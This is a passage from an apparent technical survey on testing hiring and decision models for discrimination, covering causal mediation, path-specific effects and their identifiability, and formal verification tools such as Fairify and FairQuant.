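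The EEOC has also been withdrawing its guidance on particular mediators. Chockler and Halpern gave a record of prior incarceration as an example of a variable whose status is disputed. In October 2026, the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which since 1978 have told employers how to show that a test with an adverse impact is job-related. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

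None of these changes alters what a model does with a criminal record. If a model deducts 5 points for a conviction, and convictions are more common in one group, both facts remain true whatever the agency's policy. Testers would do well to report the size of each pathway's effect separately from any judgment about whether it is wrongful, and to state which law, as of what date, that judgment assumes.

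### Experience that earlier discrimination cut short

In the hiring example, women have two fewer years of experience than men. Suppose they lost one of those years because earlier employers turned them away for being women. The model deducts 2 points for that year. It isn't obvious whether experience then counts as a qualification or as a way for the earlier discrimination to affect the model's decision.

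It may well be both. Someone who has done a job for six years has usually learned less than someone who has done it for eight, whatever the reason for the difference. The new employer didn't cause that gap and would be harmed by weaker work. But the applicant loses a second time because of a wrong done to her. If most employers score experience in the same way, the first rejections also make later ones more likely, and the gap may grow.

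Other people's conduct and choices determined how many years of experience the women have, but the employer chose how many points to give for each year. *Griggs* supports holding the employer responsible for that choice. Duke Power did not run the segregated schools that had put black applicants at a disadvantage, yet the Court held it liable for requirements that turned this disadvantage into lost jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel instead stresses that the practice itself, not external factors, must cause the disparity, and that the law should shield businesses from disparities "they did not create". On a strict reading, that might protect the employer here, because it did not create the missing year. On a looser reading, the employer created the difference in scores by giving 2 points for each year of experience.

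Courts have often accepted length of service as a criterion. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that Title VII protects a genuine seniority system even if it perpetuates the effects of discrimination from before the Act. In *Cadman* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that employers may generally reward length of service without special justification, because experience usually helps people do their work better. A worker can still demand a justification if she produces evidence that raises serious doubts about whether experience has this effect in her job. Both cases concerned service with an employer rather than experience in general, so they are only partial guides to a hiring model.

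An analyst can avoid an all-or-nothing verdict by adding earlier rejections to the graph as a separate variable. Sex then affects experience in two ways, through those rejections and through everything else. If the analyst forbids only the first, 2 of the 4 points are wrongful. Chiappa and Gillam's method, described in the previous section, allows this separation, but Binkyte and colleagues' rule does not, because it accepts any path that contains at least one explaining variable. That seems too lenient in this case, since labelling experience as explaining would make the whole chain acceptable, including the part that begins with an employer who refused to hire women. However, application files rarely record why someone was turned down for an earlier job, so the one-year figure needed to separate the two parts would have to come from other studies or from an assumption.

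### The objection to race and sex as causes

All these calculations assume that race and sex are causes we can change, at least hypothetically, while holding other things fixed. The statistician Paul Holland challenged this assumption in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", because nobody can assign a person a different race in an experiment. Binkyte and colleagues treat this as a practical difficulty and use observational data instead. Several later writers object to the question itself.

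Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that race is a social category made up of relations and meanings, including how institutions treat its members, and not a trait that can be added to an otherwise identical person. On this view, changing only skin colour while holding those relations and meanings fixed does not change race in the sense that makes racial discrimination wrong. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" is partly an ethical term. Identifying it requires a view of what the category is and why acting on it in a certain way is unjust, and no estimate of an effect can provide that view.

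Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, meaning that we can change one mechanism and leave the others as they were. If sex has an arrow to experience, we should be able to remove the arrow without changing what the variable "sex" represents. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. Similarly, being accepted by shops is part of what makes a banknote money, rather than a separate effect of its being money. If some arrows from sex are like this, the division into direct and indirect effects has no clear meaning, because the analyst has drawn part of the cause as one of its effects.

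Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, start from what counterfactual statements mean. On a standard philosophical account, "she would have been hired had she been a man" is true if she is hired in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is a man. Applying this account requires deciding which similarities count, such as whether the man has her schooling, career breaks or hobbies. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that it may not be possible to vary social categories in this way at all, and that anyone who uses these counterfactuals should state what they take the category to be.

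The US Supreme Court faced this difficulty in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), when it considered whether firing a man for being gay is discrimination because of sex. The majority imagined the man as a woman and kept his attraction to men fixed. The employer would not have fired such a woman, so sex made the difference. Justice Alito, in dissent, instead kept the man's attraction to the same sex fixed. The employer would also have fired a woman attracted to women, so by this comparison sex made no difference. The two sides agreed about what the employer would do with each woman, so more data on its behaviour could not have settled their disagreement.

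The objection is that we cannot isolate "the effect of sex" without first saying what sex includes. This is consistent with race and sex making a difference to people's lives. An analyst could avoid part of the problem by defining sex narrowly, for instance as the entry on a birth certificate, which precedes a career and could influence it. But the result would then cover only the effect of that entry, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would deny that it captures what makes sex discrimination wrong.

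### Perceptions, components and signals

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) treat the decision-maker's perception of the attribute, rather than the attribute itself, as the cause. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Because the employer first perceives the applicant's race at a particular moment, anything that happened before then counts as background and stays fixed, and only later events can be effects.

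This reply works for tests that change a name or an entry on an application, and for comparisons of applicants with the same qualifications. It doesn't work for a test of the pathway through experience, because the applicant gained her experience before this employer saw her file. But if the same firm had employed her as an intern and then denied her assignments because of her sex, the lost experience would come after the firm perceived her sex and would count as an effect of that perception.

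The idea fits a person reading a form better than it fits a language model, which has no obvious moment of perception and may infer gender from several details together, as in Tan and colleagues' study. A tester can still define the treatment as a change to particular words, but must then argue that those words stand for gender rather than for skill or class.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, accept that race is socially constructed and describe it as a bundle of components such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood, religion and social status. Some of these components can change even though race as a whole cannot. Sen and Wasow recommend two kinds of study. One exposes a decision-maker to a racial cue, such as a name or a photograph. The other compares members of the same racial group who differ in one component, such as neighbourhood.

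This approach supports tests of single mediators, including some that Greiner and Rubin's would hold fixed. For example, comparing black applicants from two neighbourhoods could show how much an address matters to a model, but not how much race affects where people live. The comparison therefore covers only the second half of the pathway from race through address to the score. This approach also gives no total effect of race, because there is no agreed list of the components of race and the effect of one may depend on the others.

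Weinberger (2022), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal analysis more directly. Most experiments on discrimination manipulate a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself, so whether they make sense doesn't depend on whether anyone could manipulate race. Their results bear on racial discrimination because race influences decisions through such signals outside the experiment. On this view, an experimenter who changes names still relies on race being a cause, and race can be one even though it is socially constructed.

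If Weinberger is right, a name experiment can be evidence about one pathway from race to the decision, not just about names. The defence also makes it reasonable to ask about pathways that involve no signal to the decision-maker, such as the one through experience. But it doesn't tell the analyst how a particular woman's career would have gone had she been a man. A test of counterfactual fairness requires that kind of answer for every applicant, so the analyst still has to decide which facts to keep fixed.

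## When a pathway's effect can be computed from data

Even if an employer and its critics agree on the causal graph and on which pathways are wrongful, they may be unable to compute the effect along a wrongful pathway, however many applications they record. Makhlouf and colleagues give the usual criterion, which is that an effect is not identifiable if two structural causal models have the same graph and produce the same data but give different values for the effect.

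### The mediation formula

Take a graph with one mediator. Sex (A) affects the shortlisting decision (S, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no) both directly and through experience (Q). The natural direct effect is E[S(1, Q(0))] − E[S(0)]. The second term is simply the shortlisting rate for men. The first is harder, because it combines the decision for a woman with the experience the same person would have had as a man. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, derives it from ordinary records in three steps:

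1. Split the average by level of experience, where Σ adds up over all levels q: E[S(1, Q(0))] = Σ E[S(1, q) | Q(0) = q] × P(Q(0) = q).
2. Drop the condition Q(0) = q from the first factor, which is allowed if S(1, q) is independent of Q(0).
3. Replace both factors with figures from the records, which is allowed if there is no unmeasured confounding. E[S(1, q)] becomes the shortlisting rate among women with experience q, and P(Q(0) = q) becomes the share of men with that experience.

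Subtracting the rate for men gives the mediation formula:

direct effect = Σ (E[S | A = 1, Q = q] − E[S | A = 0, Q = q]) × P(Q = q | A = 0)

The same steps give Pearl's indirect effect:

indirect effect = Σ E[S | A = 0, Q = q] × (P(Q = q | A = 1) − P(Q = q | A = 0))

For example, suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women have experience. The employer shortlists 70% of experienced men and 30% of other men, but 60% of experienced women and 20% of other women. Overall, it shortlists 54% of men and 36% of women. Combining the women's shortlisting rates with the men's experience gives 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, so the direct effect is −10 percentage points. Combining the men's rates with the women's experience gives 46%, so the indirect effect is −8 points. If the records include confounders, the analyst applies the formula separately to each group of applicants with the same confounder values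 and averages the results.

### Which assumptions an experiment can check

The formula works only if every relevant combination of values occurs in the data. If some men in the records have 25 years of experience but no woman does, the records can't show how the employer treats women with 25 years. An analyst can check the data for missing combinations. If a program makes the decision, a tester can also fill the gap by running it on an invented file for a woman with 25 years of experience.

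Unmeasured confounding is harder to rule out. Suppose persistence, which nobody records, helps people gain experience and do well in the interview that decides the shortlist. If women face more obstacles to gaining experience, experienced women will tend to be more persistent than experienced men. Comparing them then understates the penalty on women. Shpitser warns that the coefficient on the protected attribute A can be misleading for this reason when the regression also includes the mediator.

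Assigning A at random rules out confounding by common causes of A and experience, or of A and the decision, but not by common causes of experience and the decision. Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that an experimenter could assign the mediator at random too. But that experiment would no longer show how A affects the mediator, so a second experiment would be needed to measure that effect.

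No experiment can check the independence in step 2. It means that knowing a person's experience as a man would not help predict the decision that person would get as a woman with a given level of experience. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it links what would happen under A = 1 with what would happen under A = 0, and nobody observes the same person under both.

The usual justification is a structural causal model with independent noise terms. In such a model, Q(0) depends only on the noise in the experience equation and S(1, q) only on the noise in the decision equation, so the two are independent. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* takes this as a sign of how much these models assume. It contrasts them with "single-world" models, which assume only independences that an experiment could in principle refute. The mediation formula doesn't follow from a single-world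 model.

The assumption can be easier to defend when a program makes the decision. If the program computes S from A and Q alone, without randomness, then S(1, q) is the same for every applicant, so it is independent of Q(0). The assumption is harder to defend when the program uses several inputs that affect one another.

### Recanting witnesses

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which path-specific effects are identifiable when a graph has several mediators and no hidden common causes. An effect is not identifiable if the graph contains a mediator they call a recanting witness. A chosen pathway runs from the attribute through this mediator to the outcome, but a second route from the mediator to the outcome is not among the chosen pathways. Computing the effect would require the mediator to take its A = 1 value along the first route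 and its A = 0 value along the second, like a witness who changes his story.

Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading patients to take antibiotics. It can also cause headaches, which affect survival by leading patients to take painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know AZT's effect on survival with the influence of antibiotics held at what it would be without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because its direct influence on survival must change with AZT while its influence through antibiotics must stay as it would be without AZT. The researcher can hold the influence of painkillers fixed without this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

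In the college admissions example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, the four-step calculation uses one value of educational opportunities to compute the test score and another to compute preparation, which makes educational opportunities a recanting witness. The calculation works if someone supplies the equations, but the graph and data alone don't determine the answer.

If there is no recanting witness, the effect has a formula. The analyst multiplies together the distributions of the variables, each given its direct causes, setting A to 1 for arrows that start a chosen pathway and to 0 for its other arrows. In the earlier model with qualification Q and name N, this gives

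E[S(0, Q(0), N(1))] = Σ E[S | A = 0, Q = q, N = n] × P(Q = q | A = 0) × P(N = n | A = 1)

The result is 11, as before, but this time the calculation uses only quantities that records could supply.

Avin and colleagues prove that if there is a recanting witness, the graph and all possible experiments together are not enough to compute the pathway's effect. Their proof starts with three equally common types of person. In one model, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the witness from 0 to 1 for the first type and lowers it from 1 to 0 for the other two. In another model, the same change lowers the witness for one type and doesn't affect it for the other two. In both models, the witness is 1 for two thirds of people when A is 0 and for one third when A is 1. An experiment can measure these shares, but it can't determine whether A changed the witness for everyone or for only one person in three.

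### Hidden common causes

Shpitser extended the criterion to graphs with hidden common causes. Two variables belong to the same district if a hidden common cause, or a chain of such links, connects them. A district is recanting if a chosen pathway and a pathway that is not chosen both go from A directly to members of the district, whether to the same member or to different ones.

A test of first names could easily involve a recanting district. Well-educated parents may be more likely to give a daughter a gender-neutral name and also more able to pay for her schooling. If nobody records the parents' education, N and Q belong to the same district. The effect through the name depends on the value N would take under A = 1 and the value Q would take under A = 0, so the district is recanting even though neither variable affects the other. Recording the parents' education puts N and Q in separate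 districts if they have no other hidden common cause.

An analyst can sometimes compute a pathway's effect despite an unrecorded common cause. Suppose persistence affects both whether an applicant earns a certificate and how the interview goes. If sex affects the certificate only through access to a training course, and the course affects the decision only through the certificate, the analyst can record access to the course instead of persistence. The effect through the course equals the effect through the certificate. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* gives a graph of this kind as an example that Pearl's earlier conditions do not cover.

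Shpitser proves that, in these graphs, a path-specific effect can be computed from the results of all possible experiments exactly when there is no recanting district. Shpitser also proves that, when there is no recanting district, the path-specific effect can be computed from observational data exactly when the total effect can. The analyst can then take the formula for the total effect and change the value of A in the appropriate factors.

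These results are complete, meaning that if the criterion gives no formula, none exists. For any graph and choice of pathways with a recanting district, Shpitser constructs two models that agree on every experiment but disagree on the effect. More data or a better statistical method therefore can't determine the effect without further assumptions. The proof that the criterion's formulas are correct relies on cross-world independence, and Shpitser warns that none of them is valid without it.

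Stronger assumptions about the equations can make the effect identifiable, and Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an example. In the first hiring example, being a woman reduces every woman's experience by exactly two years, so we can work out what a woman's experience would have been as a man by adding two years. In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) call assuming the same effect for everyone a strong assumption, because real effects usually differ between people.

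### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A small example shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose A affects W, W affects both Z and Y, and Z affects Y. W might be which of two school systems an applicant attended, Z the format of the certificate on file, and Y a flag that a screening program sets to 1 if the two don't match and 0 otherwise. The certificate always has the format of the applicant's school system, so Z = W.

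In model one, W is the result of a fair coin flip, whatever the value of A. In model two, W is the result of the flip when A is 0 and the opposite result when A is 1.

| | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Share with W = 1, in either group | one half | one half |
| Flags in the records | none | none |
| Flags if an experiment sets A or W | none | none |
| Flags if an experiment sets Z to 0 or to 1 for everyone | one half | one half |
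| Flags if an experiment sets W and Z to different values | everyone | everyone |
| Effect along A → W → Z → Y | 0 for everyone | 1 for everyone |

For the effect in the last row, W keeps its A = 0 value in the program's comparison, but Z follows the value W would have had under A = 1. In model one, these two values of W are equal, so the certificate still matches and the program flags no one. In model two, they are opposite, so the program flags every applicant. W is a recanting witness because it also affects Y without going through Z.

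The two models differ in whether a given applicant would have gone to the other school system if they had belonged to the other group. Reading the screening program's code would not show which model is correct, because its rule is the same in both. The total effect of A would not show this either, because it is zero in both. In model two, it is zero because changing A changes both the school system and the certificate, so they still match.

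The two models have different average effects even when the records contain some mismatched certificates. Shpitser's proof adds a little noise to produce them. Suppose clerks enter the wrong format at random in 1% of cases. Every combination of W and Z then occurs in both groups, and the models still agree on all observations and experiments. The average effect is still 0 in model one, and in model two it falls only to 0.98.

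An extra assumption could settle the question. If changing A from 0 to 1 never moved anyone from the second school system to the first, the equal shares would mean that it moved nobody, and the effect would be zero. The data fit this assumption, but they fit model two equally well.

### Randomized interventional effects

When a recanting witness prevents the calculation, analysts often compute a related quantity instead. The most widely used kind are randomized interventional effects. For an effect through a mediator M, the analyst replaces each person's own M(1) or M(0) with a random draw from the values that people with the same recorded background would have under A = 1 or A = 0. If G(1) and G(0) are these draws, the indirect effect is

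E[S(1, G(1))] − E[S(1, G(0))]

This answers the policy question of how the average outcome for women would change if someone assigned them experience at random from the women's distribution instead of the men's. An employer planning a training scheme might want to know that, but it doesn't show whether any particular woman lost a job because being a woman reduced her experience.

Miles argues that a measure of mediation should at least be zero when nobody has a mediated effect, and calls this the sharp null criterion. The natural indirect effect meets this criterion, but Miles proves that the randomized version can violate it when the attribute affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

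For example, suppose that for half the applicants to a job, being a woman causes a career gap, but the employer would make the same decision with or without one. The other half have no gap whether they are women or men, but the employer would reject them if they had one. Sex therefore never changes a decision by changing a gap. Suppose also that the only recorded sign of which half an applicant belongs to is a variable that sex itself affects, so the analyst can't use it as background and draws gaps at random from the whole pool. If gaps are drawn from the women's distribution, half the applicants receive one, including half of those whom the employer would reject for it, so gaps cause a quarter of all applicants to be rejected. If they are drawn from the men's distribution, gaps cause no rejections. The measured indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points, although no applicant has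 one. In Miles's own counterexample, the measured effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 percentage points in either direction, even though every value of the mediator is possible in both groups.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, quoted by Miles, expected this only in "extremely unusual settings", where the attribute affects the mediator in one group of people and the mediator affects the outcome in an entirely different group. They seem right that such complete separation is unusual. But Miles also considers an assumption that rules it out, namely that at least one person has a mediated effect if both links exist anywhere in the population. Under that assumption, the measure meets the sharp null criterion but can still have the wrong sign, even when all the individual effects go in the same direction.

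The measure can also miss an effect that everyone has. In the two-model example, a random draw of Z is equally likely to take either value whichever group it comes from, so half the applicants get a flag in both cases. The randomized effect is therefore zero in both models, even though the path-specific effect is 1 for everyone in one of them.

### Recanting twins

Iván Díaz introduced recanting twins, which apply the random draw to the witness. The analyst keeps the person's own value of the witness along the pathway of interest and replaces it along the other route with a "twin", a value drawn at random from people with the same background. The analyst then estimates how the average outcome would change if the witness responded to the attribute along one route while its value along the other came from a similar person.

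Unlike the randomized effects that Miles examined, twin effects are zero whenever the pathway has no effect for anyone. Le and colleagues show that twin effects equal the natural path-specific effects if the outcome equation is linear and has no interaction between the witness and the later mediator. They also have the right sign if the pathway's effect has the same direction for everyone.

Without these conditions, twin effects can be a poor guide to natural effects. Le and colleagues simulated 320 settings in four scenarios with interactions and with individual effects in both directions. The twin and natural effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases, and differed in which pathway had the larger effect in 15% to 56%. These differences depended strongly on how the witness's value under A = 0 was related to its value under A = 1, which no data can reveal.

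A pathway can be active even when its twin effect is zero. In the two-model example, the program compares the certificate with a twin's school system, which is another fair coin flip. Half the applicants get a flag whether the certificate follows W(1) or W(0), so the effect is zero in both models. The method has a separate term meant to detect a witness that affects the outcome along two routes, but that term is also zero here.

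### Separable components

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser avoid mixing values from different worlds by dividing the attribute into components. Each component affects only some of the variables, and the researcher asks what would happen if one component changed and the others stayed the same. A single experiment could answer this if someone could change the components separately, as a tester can with the entries in an application file. It is much harder to say what the components would be in a person's life. For example, one might have to be a part of being a woman that affects experience but nothing else.

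Dividing A doesn't help in the two-model example, because both pathways leave A by the same arrow. A researcher could divide W instead, by giving the certificate office one copy of the school record and the screening program another. If the copies differed, the program would raise a flag. But that experiment only shows what a mismatch does. It doesn't show whether a change of group would have produced one, as it would in one model but not in the other.

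*General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six approaches to mediation and finds that only recanting twins and separable effects divide the total effect by pathway. It includes a version of separable effects that allows for recanting witnesses. That version's formulas are the same as those for recanting twins, so it would also give zero in both models.

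### Hidden witnesses

An unrecorded recanting witness can also be a problem. Suppose sex affects childcare duties, which affect both career gaps and the hiring decision, and sex also affects career gaps in other ways. If childcare duties are recorded, an analyst can compute the effect of sex that goes directly to career gaps and then to the decision, because that pathway doesn't pass through childcare. If they aren't recorded, childcare duties become a hidden common cause of career gaps and the decision, which then form a recanting district.

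Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, recover this effect from two recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. In this example, the two could be requests for part-time work and distance to a nursery. Among people with the same childcare duties and background, one variable must be unrelated to sex, career gaps and the other variable. The second must be unrelated to career gaps and the decision once the analyst also accounts for sex. Both must also be detailed enough. If they are categorical, each needs at least as many categories as the hidden variable. The analyst then solves equations for "bridge functions", which use the recorded variables to reproduce averages that would otherwise require the hidden one. The analyst can't check these conditions directly because they refer to a variable that nobody recorded. The method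 also still assumes cross-world independence.

Unlike the random draws, this method keeps the original definition of the effect, but it measures only the pathway that avoids the witness. It leaves out the pathway from sex through childcare to career gaps and then to the decision. In the two-model example, A affects Z only through W, so the pathway this method measures doesn't exist, and its effect is zero in both models.

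## What a complete test could certify

Even if a tester had unlimited data, the right causal graph and full access to the model, the meaning of a pass would depend on the claim being tested. A test is sound for a claim if the claim is true of every model that passes. It is complete if it is sound and also passes every model for which the claim is true. The same test can be complete for a weak claim and unsound for a stronger one.

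### Five claims a pass might support

Suppose a model would give every applicant 10 points if they were men, but if they were women, it would give half of them 11 points and the other half 9. Sex changes every applicant's score, but its average effect is zero. With enough data, comparing average scores is a complete test of whether sex has an average effect. This model rightly passes that test, but the same comparison is an unsound test of whether sex affects anyone.

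Comparing smaller groups may help. If the applicants who gain come from the north and those who lose come from the south, comparing within each region gives +1 in the north and −1 in the south. But if nobody recorded what separates the two halves, every recorded subgroup may contain as many gainers as losers. A tester might still notice that women's scores vary while men's don't. That difference disappears if half the applicants would score 10 as men and 11 as women, and the other half 11 as men and 10 as women. Men and women would then each have equal numbers of 10s and 11s, and no experiment that scores each applicant only once could distinguish this model from one that ignores sex.

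A pass might support any of five claims, here from strongest to weakest:

| Claim | A model that meets this claim but not the one above it |
|---|---|
| The graph contains no such pathway | (strongest claim) |
| The equations never respond along the pathway | The model receives an entry for sex and multiplies it by zero |
| The pathway affects no individual | The model deducts 10 points from women with over 40 years of experience, and nobody in the pool has that much |
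| The pathway has no average effect in any measured subgroup | Half the applicants gain a point, half lose one, and no recorded variable tells them apart |
| The pathway has no average effect overall | Northerners gain a point and southerners lose one, in equal numbers |

Each claim implies those below it, provided that the graph is right. An analyst who forgets an arrow can "prove" the strongest claim without looking at the model. The claim about individuals may also become false when the pool of applicants changes. For example, the model that penalises very experienced women affects nobody this year, but one such woman may apply next year.

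Every equation along an indirect pathway can respond to its input without the pathway affecting anyone's decision. In the previous section's example, sex affects whether some applicants have a career gap, and a gap affects the decision only for other applicants, so no decision depends on sex through a gap.

### Admissibility and power

Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure of discrimination admissible for a pathway if it is zero in every model that lacks the pathway. A nonzero value of such a measure therefore proves that the pathway exists.

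A measure is admissible for a causal pathway if it is zero whenever that pathway is absent. The plain gap between two groups is not admissible for any single pathway, as two models of university admissions show. In the first, half the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments, and the university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of the rest, regardless of sex. It therefore admits 45% of women and 59% of men. In the second, the university ignores the department and admits 10% of women and 24% of men. The gap is 14 percentage points in both, although the first model has no direct pathway from sex to admission and the second has no indirect pathway through department. The natural direct and indirect effects distinguish the two models, and each is admissible for its own pathway.

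Admissibility is only half of what a complete test needs. A test based on an admissible measure passes every model that lacks the pathway, so a model that fails must have it. But the test may also pass models that have the pathway, so a pass doesn't show that the pathway is absent.

Power ranks admissible measures by how much they miss. One measure is more powerful than another if, in every model where it is zero, the other is zero too. In the start-up example, where the employer treats younger and older women in opposite ways, the average direct effect is zero. Among women alone it is 3.6 percentage points, and within each age group it is 20. Under the standard fairness model, the measures of a direct effect run as follows, from least to most powerful:

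1. the average over everyone;
2. the average within each protected group;
3. the average among people with the same confounders, such as age;
4. the average among people who also share other recorded facts, such as education;
5. the effect on each individual.

The same order holds for indirect effects. A model passes at a middle level only if it shows no effect in any group at that level, because a pass in one group covers only that group. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a second start-up, which gives men a 10-point advantage unless the applicant's education level is above 20. The average direct effect is 9.2 points. When the company is sued, it replies that it is mainly interested in highly educated people and treats highly educated women and men alike. The reply is true, but most applicants are below that level.

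More powerful measures are usually harder to compute. Under the standard fairness model, ordinary records are enough to compute measures at the first three levels. Effects within groups defined by a mediator or by the decision people received are in general not identifiable from those records, and neither are effects on individuals. Plečko and Bareinboim could calculate the zero for highly educated applicants because they had written the equations themselves. A court with only the company's records would need further assumptions.

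### A complete test that needs only a graph

Some questions can be answered completely from a causal graph, without data. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask when the task given to a model rewards unfairness. They extend a causal graph with the decision and the objective the designer uses to judge it. An attribute has a response incentive if every optimal decision rule responds to it.

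Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the assumed graph, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The test has two steps:

1. For each input, ask whether it could still carry information about the objective once the other inputs and the prediction are known. If it could not, delete its arrow to the prediction.
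2. Look for a chain of arrows from the attribute to the prediction in what remains.

Gender gives the university no information about grades, so the arrow from gender to the prediction is removed. The arrow from school to the prediction stays, so there is still a path from race through school to the prediction. The graph therefore rules out a response incentive on gender, even though gender is an input to the predictor, but allows one on race, which is not an input.

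Everitt and colleagues prove that this criterion is sound and complete. If no chain remains, at least one optimal predictor doesn't respond to the attribute, whatever the equations are. If a chain remains, some equations that fit the graph make every optimal predictor respond. They also prove that an attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal predictors are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. A designer can use these results before training a model. In the example, withholding the high school from the predictor removes the incentive on race.

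The criterion can't be used to judge a particular trained model, because it concerns optimal predictors and real models are rarely optimal. Suppose the women in a training set of a few hundred students happened to get slightly better grades. A predictor fitted to these records may raise its predictions for women, although nothing in the graph justifies this. Conversely, the chain from race may remain in the graph, but if all the schools in the region are equally good, using them doesn't improve a predictor's accuracy.

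The criterion also doesn't distinguish between causal pathways. Counterfactual fairness rules out influence through any of them, so the criterion can't help a university that accepts the influence of race through education but not through the school's reputation. Everitt and colleagues leave a version for path-specific effects to future work. They also note that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives.

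### Checking every possible file

The direct pathway through a program is easier to test than any pathway in the social graph, because a tester can run the program twice on the same file and change only the entry for sex. This shows the effect on an individual file, which records of past decisions cannot show. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool based on this idea. The paper defines causal discrimination as the share of possible inputs for which changing only the protected attribute changes the program's output, and Themis estimates that share by generating inputs at random. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) cites the earlier paper's argument that comparisons between groups can miss discrimination when a program discriminates against each group by the same amount.

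A random sample can't cover every possible applicant. If a tester finds no discrimination in 10,000 random files, they can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 0.03% of all possible files. But *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) reports that a credit dataset researchers often use allows more than 435 trillion different applicants, so discrimination could still affect about 130 billion of them.

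To cover every file, Biswas and Rajan turn the question into logic. Their tool, Fairify, makes two copies of a neural network and asks a solver to find two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but receive different decisions. It gives one of three answers:

- a counterexample, meaning a pair of files that the network treats differently;
- a certificate that no such pair exists;
- "unknown", if time runs out first.

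This is hard because each neuron in the network either passes on a signal or stays at zero, so the solver may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons. Biswas and Rajan therefore divide the possible inputs into regions, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within a small region, many neurons always stay at zero, and Fairify can remove them without changing any decision. If the solver still can't finish, Fairify also removes neurons that are almost always at zero. A certificate then covers only the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest the developer could use in place of the original.

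Fairify was tested on 25 networks that predict credit risk, income or a bank customer's response to an offer. Each had at most a few hundred neurons. Given 30 hours per network, the solver alone reached an answer for one. Fairify reached an answer for 19 in 30 minutes each, and for three of the other six with longer time limits and smaller regions. All 22 answers were counterexamples.

For one income network, it took 21 seconds to find a counterexample, a pair of 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week and differed only in race. Few real people resemble them. An exhaustive check covers how the network would treat any possible input, so one unlikely pair is enough to fail a network that has never treated an actual applicant differently. Separate certificates for regions of the input space can therefore be more useful than a single verdict on the whole network. For a marketing network, Fairify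 examined 139 of 510 regions before time ran out. It certified 108, found counterexamples in 27 and could not decide the other 4.

### Measuring how much of the input space is fair

FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, checks ranges of inputs instead of single applicants and calculates what share of the possible inputs it can certify. In their small example, a network scores applicants on an interview mark from 1 to 5, sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, and gives a positive decision if the output is above zero. For interview marks of 4 and 5, the output must lie between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men, so every applicant in this region gets a positive decision. The region contains 12 of the 30 possible pairs of applicants who differ only in sex, so FairQuant certifies 40% of the inputs in one step. It then splits the rest into smaller regions and repeats the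 calculation.

Kim and colleagues tested the same 25 networks and seven more that they trained to predict reoffending, the largest with 10,000 hidden neurons. FairQuant took 101 seconds on the largest and at most about 8 minutes on any of them. It found counterexamples in all 32 networks, while Fairify, given 30 minutes per network, found them in only 20, so a result of "unknown" is not evidence that a network is fair.

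The share of inputs certified ranged from 19% to 99.8%. For the reoffending networks it was 97% to 98%, and FairQuant showed that the remaining inputs all received a different decision when race changed. These networks use only six features, which probably contributed as much to the high share as the method did. The percentages count every possible input equally, so 98% of inputs need not mean 98% of defendants. Kim and colleagues say the method could weight inputs by how common they are.

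A pair of files can show that a network discriminates, but not how erratically its output changes when there are more than two groups. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) counts how many clearly different outputs a network gives when the protected attributes take every possible combination of values and the rest of the file stays the same. Its tool, HyFair, uses a solver to find a first counterexample and then searches randomly around it for worse ones. In an income network with 90 combinations, the worst files had 19 different outputs, but on average only about 4 of the 2,245 counterexamples found were this bad. The random part of the search can't certify anything, but a developer can use its results to decide which failures to look at first.

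Kim and colleagues attribute Fairify's long running times to the solver, which has to represent each neuron's calculation exactly. FairQuant uses ranges that are quicker to compute but may be wider than the true ones, so it may have to split a region several times before certifying any of it.

None of these tools handles a language model that reads résumés. They take a fixed list of numbers as input, whereas a language model takes free text and has billions of parameters.

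### Training a network to pass

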